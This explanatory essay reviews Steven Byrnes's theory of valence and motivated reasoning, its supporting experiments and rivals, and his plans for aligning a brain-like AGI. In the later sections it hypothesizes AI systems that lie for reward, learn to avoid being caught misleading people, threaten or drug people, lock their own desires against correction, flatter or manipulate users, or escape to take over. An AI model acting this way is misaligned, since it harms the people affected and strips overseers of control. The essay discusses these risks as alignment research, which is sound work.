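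Another problem is that Byrnes defines involuntary attention to cover everything that valence doesn't control, so he can use it to explain any unpleasant thought that persists. A fair test would need a separate measure of anxiety. If he is right, calming the parent's body should stop the rumination even without news of the child.

Readers disagreed about how important the exception is. One wrote that their brain looks for what could go wrong whenever they imagine anything, and thought this belonged at the centre of the theory. Another argued that only extreme worry makes people check their plans properly. Byrnes replied that slight, occasional anxiety about publishing something embarrassing probably improves his own work. If mild worry often has this effect, people look for flaws in their plans more readily than the engineer example suggests.

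### When approval becomes part of a concept

Valence can also affect beliefs without changing which evidence a person collects. The world-model forms concepts by grouping similar things together. In Byrnes's theory, the brain senses its own valence, so he argues that the world-model treats having similar valence as one way for things to be similar.

This matters a great deal for "pest" or "flourishing" but hardly at all for "bird", since people put birds they like and birds they dislike in the same category. Byrnes thinks "cult" is often like "pest", and means roughly a tight-knit group that shares an ideology and that the speaker dislikes. He sees nothing wrong with this unless the speaker also insists that the word is a neutral description. Checklists for recognizing cults encourage this mistake, because they never list "the group is bad".

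The problem remains even when people try to be objective. Suppose two people want to judge only whether Ahmed is a talented ballet dancer. "Talented" is a word of approval, so if they dislike Ahmed, he will seem less talented to them. They can learn to correct for this and may correct too much, which is one reason Byrnes finds experiments on such judgments hard to interpret.

Byrnes guesses that this feedback is useful overall, because people need concepts mainly to make decisions, and whether something is good or bad is highly relevant to a decision. The commenter who doubted the feedback thought the brain could form the same categories without sensing its own valence. If so, the existence of words like "cult" is not evidence for the feedback.

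### Experiments on the halo effect

The halo effect is the influence of a general good or bad impression of something on people's answers to specific questions about it. Simon and Read describe a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which students saw a teacher behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw him behave coldly found him less attractive and his French accent more irritating, although his looks and accent were the same either way. They insisted that his looks and accent had made them dislike him, not the reverse.

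Psychologists who study judgments of technology call a similar effect the affect heuristic, and Byrnes treats the two terms as synonyms. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and pesticides. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds for each answer, and the rest had no time limit. Students who gave an item a higher benefit rating than their peers tended to give it a lower risk rating. The correlation between the two ratings averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The researchers concluded that people in a hurry rely more on their general feeling about an item.

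In their second study, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each and rated them again. Each text described either the risks or the benefits as high or low. After students read that the risks of nuclear power were low, their average rating of its risks fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text was only about risks. Individual answers were less consistent. A text moved the rating it was meant to change in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

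Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Across the technologies and texts, changes in risk and benefit ratings were again strongly and negatively correlated, at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. The one exception was that people who read that a technology had few benefits did not judge it to be riskier. Efendic and colleagues pointed out that neither they nor the original researchers had shown that feelings caused the effect.

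Byrnes accepts the results but suspects they partly reflect respondents misunderstanding the question. People often ask a factual question when they want to know whether someone is for or against a thing, so a respondent asked how beneficial food preservatives are may instead answer whether they are good overall. Finucane and colleagues had considered a similar possibility, that people deliberately subtract risks from benefits, and used time pressure to make this difficult. Time pressure doesn't rule out Byrnes's explanation, because people in a hurry may be more likely to misread a question.

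The exception in the replication is a problem for both explanations. Learning that a technology has few benefits should make people like it less and judge it riskier, whether they rely on a general feeling or take "risky" to mean "bad". Assuming that they misread only "beneficial" wouldn't explain why they lowered their estimates of risk after reading that the benefits were high. Researchers could test Byrnes's reading by asking for something harder to mistake for a question about approval, such as the expected number of deaths per year.

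### When the halo effect is sound evidence

Relying on a general impression isn't always a mistake, as Byrnes notes, citing a 1993 paper by Murphy and colleagues. Good qualities often go together. For example, talented people are somewhat more likely than others to be conscientious, and a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes good tyres.

Byrnes adds that the way people acquire valences helps to make this true. If murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would come to dislike purple shirts. They would later notice that people with one bad trait, being a murderer, often had another, wearing purple, and their dislike would reflect a real correlation. One person's valences can also be evidence for someone else. If Byrnes likes "fleeps" and dislikes "floops", even someone who doesn't know either word has weak evidence that a fleep is not a kind of floop.

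A general impression is therefore useful when the qualities are correlated and better evidence is lacking. The students in Oregon had less reason to rely on one. Finucane and colleagues argue that risks and benefits tend to rise together among technologies in use, because people would ban anything that was dangerous and useless. If so, learning that a technology has low risks is no reason to think it has high benefits.

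### Rival explanations

One rival theory, developed by the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel, holds that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. As Rigoli (2026) summarizes the argument in *Bayes or Pascal?*, conscious liars give signs that others may notice. People who believe their own falsehoods don't give these signs, and others punish them less if the truth comes out. Byrnes thinks this is probably part of the explanation, but he would expect some bias in any mind that chooses what to think about, even if it had no one to persuade.

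Private beliefs could help distinguish the two theories. If bias evolved for persuasion, it should be weak in beliefs that nobody else will hear about. On Byrnes's account, the engineer would avoid thinking about flaws even in something she was making for herself. Either theory can explain why the people who had to argue for a position came to believe it, since they had someone to persuade and also wanted to win.

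Simon and Read explain bias by coherence. They describe reasoning as a network in which beliefs, evidence and feelings support or oppose one another, and which settles into the most coherent state available. They measure coherence as

C = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ is how strongly a person accepts item i, with negative values for rejection. The weight wᵢⱼ is positive if items i and j support each other and negative if they conflict. Accepting two conflicting items lowers C, so the person tends to accept one of them less strongly. They may change the conclusion to fit the evidence, or keep the conclusion and reinterpret the evidence.

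In a 1999 experiment by Holyoak and Simon, participants decided an invented libel case with six disputed points. One was whether the internet is more like a telephone system or a newspaper. When participants considered this question separately, their answers barely correlated with their later verdicts (−0.03). After they decided the case, the correlation was 0.68. Byrnes's account of selective attention doesn't easily explain this, because everyone had the same evidence and nothing to gain from either verdict. He could say that participants dwelt on the points that favoured one side, but he would have to explain why they wanted that side to win.

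Simon and Read mostly leave aside how people get their evidence, which is what Byrnes explains best, so both accounts could be right. To test which matters more, researchers could give everyone the same evidence and make sure they considered all of it. That should remove much of the bias if selection is the main cause, but little of it if coherence is.

Rigoli's own theory is that beliefs result from unconscious decisions. The brain first estimates how likely each hypothesis is, then adopts the one with the highest expected value:

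V(A) = Σ P(H | O) × V(A, H)

A is the hypothesis the person accepts, O is the evidence, and the sum runs over every hypothesis H that could be true. In Rigoli's example, accepting that the climate is changing is worth 10 to someone if it is true and 2 if it is false, and the evidence gives it a probability of 20%. The expected value of accepting it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If accepting the alternative is worth only 2, the person will sincerely believe in climate change.

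On this theory, bias depends on how bad different mistakes would be, and people don't generally believe whatever they would like to be true. Rigoli reports mixed evidence for such wishful thinking, but reports that the consequences of mistakes do affect judgments. For example, Harris and colleagues (2009) described a child who picks and eats apples in an orchard where some are poisonous. Participants thought the child was more likely to pick a poisonous apple if the father could respond to their estimate by putting up a fence.

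This seems to favour Rigoli, because people who avoid unpleasant thoughts shouldn't raise their estimates. However, participants knew that the father might act on their answer, so they may have given a cautious number that they didn't quite believe. A better test would keep the evidence and people's attention the same, change only how bad a mistake would be, and look for signs of belief other than a stated estimate. Rigoli's theory implies that the belief would change, while Byrnes's implies that it wouldn't, because he thinks desires affect beliefs only through attention, action and concepts.

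Byrnes's theory has an advantage over Rigoli's in explaining why even a huge reward can't make people believe just anything. Rigoli considers someone who would receive a billion dollars for believing that Putin is the president of the United States. He has to assume that value has an upper limit, or his theory would predict that the person would believe it. Byrnes doesn't need this assumption, because in his theory rewards don't train the world-model.

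### Whether an AGI would reason with bias

If Byrnes is right about the causes of motivated reasoning, it isn't limited to humans. He argues that a brain-like AGI could use all its intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn. Any AI that can do this will be open to motivated reasoning, because its desires will influence its data. He doubts that an AI that can't do this will ever do innovative science as well as people do. He called this argument "pretty watertight", but his claim about the second kind of AI is a prediction. In 2023 he gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of that kind, but newer systems that plan their own searches and reason at length don't fit neatly into either category.

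One commenter doubted that the problem is so fundamental, suggesting that programmers might let an AI adjust how it evaluates thoughts so that it could imagine a failure without being put off. Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that this wouldn't work. Planning and looking for flaws are often mixed together, and an AI needs a common scale for comparing them to decide how much time to give each. He thought learned habits would handle this more flexibly than a rule in the source code.

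He also expects a sufficiently intelligent AGI to learn such habits, because it would see that accurate beliefs are useful and would find ways to counteract its biases. He says, only partly as a joke, that people should send it to rationality classes and have it read *The Scout Mindset*, Julia Galef's book about wanting to see things as they are. But his umbrella example suggests that an AGI would learn to correct itself fastest where its mistakes soon caused it trouble, and more slowly about the distant consequences of its plans.

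Another commenter proposed training AIs to forecast. Apart from learning to predict their immediate data, their only innate drive would be to do well in forecasting tournaments or prediction markets. Programmers could also reward them for reasoning in ways that usually lead to good predictions. Byrnes liked the idea of rewarding forecasts but wouldn't make it an AGI's only motivation. He thought rewarding the reasoning too would be largely redundant, because a critic trained on forecasting would already learn to favour good habits of reasoning.

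People who try to predict what AGI will do have the same difficulty, since they get little feedback. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (May 2026), Seth Herd argues that bias has the most influence where direct evidence is scarce, as in AI alignment research. Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases for a US intelligence research programme from 2011 to 2014, also thinks that experiments understate the problem, because bias enters at several stages of thinking and its effects compound. In a hypothetical case where each of five stages multiplies the odds of a favoured conclusion by 1.2, even odds become about 2.5 to 1.

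One reader objected that some apparent bias is efficient. Someone who has examined a hundred arguments against their position and found them all weak can reasonably give less weight to the next one. This reasoning is sound if the hundred arguments were a fair sample and the person judged them fairly, but Byrnes's theory gives reasons to doubt both.

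## Using the theory to steer an AGI's motivations

If valence determines what a brain-like AGI pursues, its programmers could steer it either by editing the valence of a concept directly or by writing a reward function that leads the AGI to develop good desires. Byrnes has sketched a plan of each type. In his December 2025 review, *My AGI safety research*, he wrote that both have severe and possibly unsolvable problems.

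### The scenario and the dispute over language models

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that researchers have worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and have built a powerful AGI on the same principles. It pursues reward ruthlessly and will lie to get it. The programmers know this and ask him what reward function they should write instead. Other groups will probably have a similar AGI within two years, and it needs so little computing power that governments would struggle to track who is training one. Efforts to pause AI development have failed. Byrnes thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for the plan most likely to prevent it.

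The scenario assumes that powerful AI comes from an algorithm like the brain's and not from language models. In December 2025 Byrnes guessed that language models would plateau before they reached AGI, though he admitted they hadn't yet. By AGI he means something like a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself.

Language models have improved a great deal since then, and agents built from them now complete many long software tasks with little help. This progress makes an early plateau look less likely, but it doesn't refute Byrnes's guess, because systems that work under supervision still don't meet his definition.

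Byrnes also defends his work as a hedge, because nobody knows which kind of algorithm will lead to AGI and far fewer safety researchers are preparing for the brain-like kind than for other kinds. Some of his work might apply to language models too. In 2023 he said that his plan for editing desires could become directly relevant if developers built reinforcement-learning agents out of them. But the plan requires desires that programmers can find and edit separately from behaviour. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have such desires, but considers the distinction between desires and behaviour fuzzy in language models trained on human feedback.

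One commenter thought language models would be easier to align, because they imitate people and the human-like character they present might gain control of the system that produces it. Byrnes replied that the character could be deceptive, since a story about a villain pretending to be kind can be identical to a story about a kind person until the villain drops the act.

### Planting a desire

Byrnes published his plan for editing desires in 2023 and called it mediocre. It begins with an example in which the person you admire most tells you the moon is wonderful, and this affects you deeply. You might start collecting moon-themed trading cards or volunteer for a NASA mission, and you would want to stop a villain from blowing the moon up. In Byrnes's terms, the valence of "the moon" has risen.

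Programmers could make a similar change to an AGI. They would first let it learn about the world, perhaps only by watching videos, until it had the concept "human flourishing". Then they would look for the neurons that become active when someone in a video says those words, and check what else activates them. Finally, they would edit the critic to give their pattern of activity a very high valence. They would have to do this after the AGI understood the concept but before it was able and willing to resist the change.

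Setting every other valence to zero would probably make the AGI incompetent. For example, each time it needed to charge its battery, it would have to work out that doing so served human flourishing. Byrnes suggested letting the old valences fade gradually while the AGI relearned which habits were useful.

Byrnes chose "human flourishing" because people can recognize examples of it. He had no idea what the result of coherent extrapolated volition would look like, so he doubted that an AGI could compare real situations with that concept. To find the neurons for "I am being helpful", programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it was sincere.

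The plan also needs the AGI to dislike losing what it loves. The weighted-average model gets this wrong, along with other thoughts of the form "X is about to end". Byrnes suggested in 2023 that such a thought has two steps, in which X is present and then absent, and that the brain responds to the drop in valence, though he was unsure of the details. If flourishing has valence +10 and its absence has valence 0, the change is −10. His 2026 revision gives innate drives a larger part in such reactions, but an AGI built to this plan would have no human social drives.

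Even a successful edit might not last. Byrnes's later reasoning about liking and admiring people implies that an enthusiasm someone picks up from an admired person will fade unless something keeps rewarding it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a version of the plan in which the code keeps the planted desire from fading and any other desire from becoming as strong.

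Byrnes cites no experiment in which anyone has edited the value of a concept inside a trained agent. His argument for the plan relies on his theory and the comparison with people.

### How a planted desire could fail

The programmers might pick out the wrong concept, such as "a person saying 'human flourishing' in a video". Byrnes proposes studying the neurons more carefully before making the edit. He adds that the AGI must understand that videos aren't real, and might need some training in a robot body to learn this. Such training could put a careful developer behind its competitors.

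Useful habits could also become ends in themselves. If keeping a to-do list helps people flourish, the list acquires some valence of its own, and nothing in the code marks it as only a means. Byrnes hoped that the list would always have less valence than flourishing. His learning rule gives little reason to expect this, since in the café example, setting out became nearly as attractive as arriving. The 2025 version would avoid the problem by limiting the strength of other desires, if programmers can make the limit work.

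Byrnes thinks that an AGI that wanted people to flourish wouldn't plan to deceive itself into believing that they were, because it would evaluate that plan, like any other thought, with its current desires. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. This answers the worry about deliberate self-deception, but motivated reasoning doesn't require a plan. An AGI that found evidence of misery unpleasant might look for less of it.

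One commenter objected that people make this kind of mistake all the time, because nobody can value what they can't perceive. The commenter argued that if someone can't tell a genuine smile from a forced one, in practice they care about the shape of people's lips. Byrnes replied that he can care about creatures too far away for him ever to observe. The commenter then said the problem was how people represent things in their minds, not whether they can observe them.

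The objection is strong in that form, because an AGI can protect flourishing only as well as it understands what flourishing is. People can correct some mistakes of this kind through experience. The commenter's example was a child who loves sweets, eats too many and then wants fewer. Byrnes attributes the change to an innate circuit that responds to feeling sick. But he deliberately left such circuits out of this plan, so the AGI would have nothing similar to correct its idea of flourishing.

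Byrnes worries most that the concept of "human flourishing" might split into parts as the AGI learns. The concept is a loose bundle of associations, and new technology could create situations that fit some of them and not others. He gives a present-day example with the concept of helpfulness, asking whether it is helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. A person would think about the question from several angles and notice how each one felt. An AGI without social instincts might form a preference almost at random. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that have no valence, and become indifferent to people.

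In 2023 Byrnes could only hope that this would turn out well. By 2025 he was more pessimistic, partly because he had noticed that the concept of "flourishing" only seems to handle new cases easily. "Flourishing" largely means "good", so people judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing by consulting their own feelings about it. The AGI would have the concept without those feelings.

A commenter doubted that the AGI would be so helpless, since language models such as Anthropic's Claude already reason about fairly unusual moral cases using intuitions from training. The commenter also thought that people learn much of their morality from culture, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they saw slaves suffering every day. Byrnes had already argued that strange scenarios are not really new to a language model, because the internet is full of science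 fiction and people's reactions to it. That is a fair point about existing tests, but it makes his prediction hard to check until something truly new happens.

### Building in social drives

Byrnes's other plan is to give the AGI a reward function modelled on human social instincts. At least a few people turn out wise and kind, so he thinks it could work in principle. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he attributes several of these instincts to a single brain circuit. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend feels good and unpleasant to believe they are suffering. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend is thinking about you. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of talking to someone called Zoe. He feels good when she seems to, so he comes to want her to like him and what he is doing.

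The same circuit rewards people for provoking their enemies and for seeing them suffer. Byrnes would leave this out by fixing the AGI's setting permanently at "friend". The one complication he sees is that an AGI that never felt spite might fail to understand it in people.

These rewards depend on what the AGI believes, so they can work when nobody is watching. Byrnes illustrates this with an imaginary button that would give whoever pressed it a bubble tea but destroy a planet of happy aliens whom nobody could ever observe. Most people would refuse to press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. An AGI whose rewards depended only on its visible behaviour would learn that breaking rules is rewarding whenever it isn't caught.

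The brain needs a special arrangement to do this. If it punished you only for seeing a big spider, you would soon learn to close your eyes. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit receives a learned prediction that also responds to the belief that a spider is nearby, so the fear continues even when your eyes are closed. He proposes that sympathy works similarly. The brain learns to recognize people when they are present and stops updating this recognition when they are absent, so it doesn't learn that absent friends don't matter.

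AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special reward, because it follows from the way brains learn what is rewarding. If so, an AGI might develop empathy without being designed to. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). He points out that people easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta, and so could learn to tell another person's pain from their own.

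Byrnes expects that a powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward would ruthlessly maximize pleasure. It might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or kill them and fill the universe with whatever feels the most pleasure. Sympathy also gives people a reason to look away from suffering or to convince themselves that the sufferer is fine. It can also attach to the wrong things, so an AGI might neglect people or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

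Approval Reward alone could produce an AGI that brainwashed people into adoring it. But Byrnes thinks it also produces pride, which can depend on the imagined approval of someone who can't be brainwashed, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. An AGI that was proud of being honest and respecting people's wishes might refuse to drug them even if the drugs would make them happier. Byrnes therefore wants both drives, so that sympathy makes the AGI care how people feel and pride limits how it acts on that concern.

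Byrnes argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy should matter without taking over, because extremely strong sympathy overwhelms everything else and extremely weak sympathy has no effect. He concedes that this argument isn't airtight, and it doesn't tell programmers which strength to choose.

In December 2025, Byrnes's main worry was that human instincts might have good effects only in agents that live at human speed among others of similar power. For example, people may be honest partly because they could get caught, while a superintelligence could be sure of getting away with a lie. Byrnes examined his own honesty and found that he fears being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind. He also readily disagrees with people in public when he is confident that he is right. He concluded that pride matters more to him than the risk of getting caught, and that such motives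 can survive great differences in power under the right conditions. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one person's introspection and he has never had the power of a superintelligence.

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on *Social drives 2* (2025), is that Approval Reward can keep people enforcing a norm, but something else must have started it. Byrnes agreed that social patterns may first arise for other reasons. This suggests that what an AGI took pride in would depend heavily on which norms it encountered.

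Others disagree about how closely an AGI should resemble a human. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports Byrnes's view that alignment researchers can learn from how the brain's innate circuits train the rest of it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives only need to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually encounters, even if they are very different from a person's.

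### When to stop changing what the AGI wants

Both plans face a dilemma about learning. Suppose an AGI gets a reward whenever people say they are satisfied. At first it learns to help them. If its desires keep updating, it may eventually discover that threatening their families earns more reward. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, because learning has fitted the AGI's desires too closely to a flawed reward function.

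The programmers could stop the updates before this happened by setting the learning rate α to zero. But the AGI would keep learning about the world, so its idea of "helping" could change until the old desire no longer meant what the programmers intended. This is under-sculpting, and the 2023 plan is an extreme case of it.

Stopping the updates to an AGI's desires early might not preserve a good desire, because a bad one may form first. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", since people react only when they notice they've been misled. An AGI might also stop the updates itself, as he does when he avoids cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. That would help if its desires were already good, but otherwise it would prevent programmers from correcting them.

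A related dilemma is whether to let the AGI's values change over time. If programmers permanently fix a value such as "torture is bad", they may prevent moral progress and build an AGI that breaks when the world changes. If they don't, they can't predict what the AGI will eventually want.

Byrnes finds every option unattractive, but he leans towards continuing the updates and leaving values open to change. Human values are already open to change in this way, and he hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect what it cared about. One commenter suggested an AGI that predicts where a change to itself would lead and can reject the change if the result is torture. This would help only if the AGI already had good enough values to judge the result.

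### An AGI that takes pride in the truth

In the 2026 notes, Byrnes tentatively prefers an AGI that loves working out what is true and tells people even when they don't want to hear it. It would study how to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence and explain the options, but leave the decision to people. By giving advice instead of deploying new technology, it could postpone some of the changes that might break up its concepts. It couldn't postpone all of them, because philosophical thinking alone might change how it sees the world.

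To explain where such pride might come from, Byrnes describes a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. The man may be proud because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine, has come to admire others who love it, and takes pride in being like them. Byrnes hopes that an AGI with an innate dislike of confusion would similarly come to admire honest, insightful people. If it only wanted approval, it would probably learn to seem honest instead.

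Byrnes compares the truth-seeking AGI with two main alternatives. An AGI that acted on its own could protect the world more reliably, but everything would depend on whether it had the right idea of a good future. An obedient assistant would tend to flatter people if it wanted their immediate approval, and to manipulate them if it wanted their eventual approval. With the truth-seeking AGI, people might ignore its advice, or it might care so much about the future that it escaped to act on the advice itself. Byrnes says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but every other plan he can think of seems worse to him. He also admits that he may like it partly because the AGI would resemble him.

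One commenter questioned Byrnes's use of truth-seeking people as a model for an AGI, arguing that such people have to choose which truths to pursue and that an unconscious desire for status may guide the choice. Byrnes replied that status is too abstract to be an innate goal, and that people sometimes defend principles even when they expect only scorn for it. He would also give the AGI some long-term goals to guide its choice of subjects.

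Another commenter preferred a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to make AIs risk-averse, so that they would accept a modest, certain payment rather than gamble on a takeover. Byrnes replied that such an AI might also prefer flattery to honest advice. In an example with invented numbers, the AI assigns 10 to taking over, 9 to being paid and surviving, 6 to being paid before a rival superintelligence destroys it, and 0 to being destroyed unpaid. A rebellion with a 50% chance of success is then worth 5, while pleasing but useless advice is worth a certain 6. Honest advice, which earns nothing if people reject it, is worth more than that only if the chance that they accept it and it works is above two thirds.

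The commenter answered that people could defer to the AI, which would make honest advice almost certain to succeed. Byrnes objected that an AI whose plans nobody checks has already escaped human control. The commenter granted that this was a real flaw but still thought the proposal could work.

Byrnes says his new ideas badly need more scrutiny. He next plans to study how differences in people's innate drives produce different personalities, hoping to learn why some adults become sincere truth-seekers. One reader who had looked into the subject warned that there is little research connecting personality to genes or the brain, so Byrnes might have to start almost from scratch.
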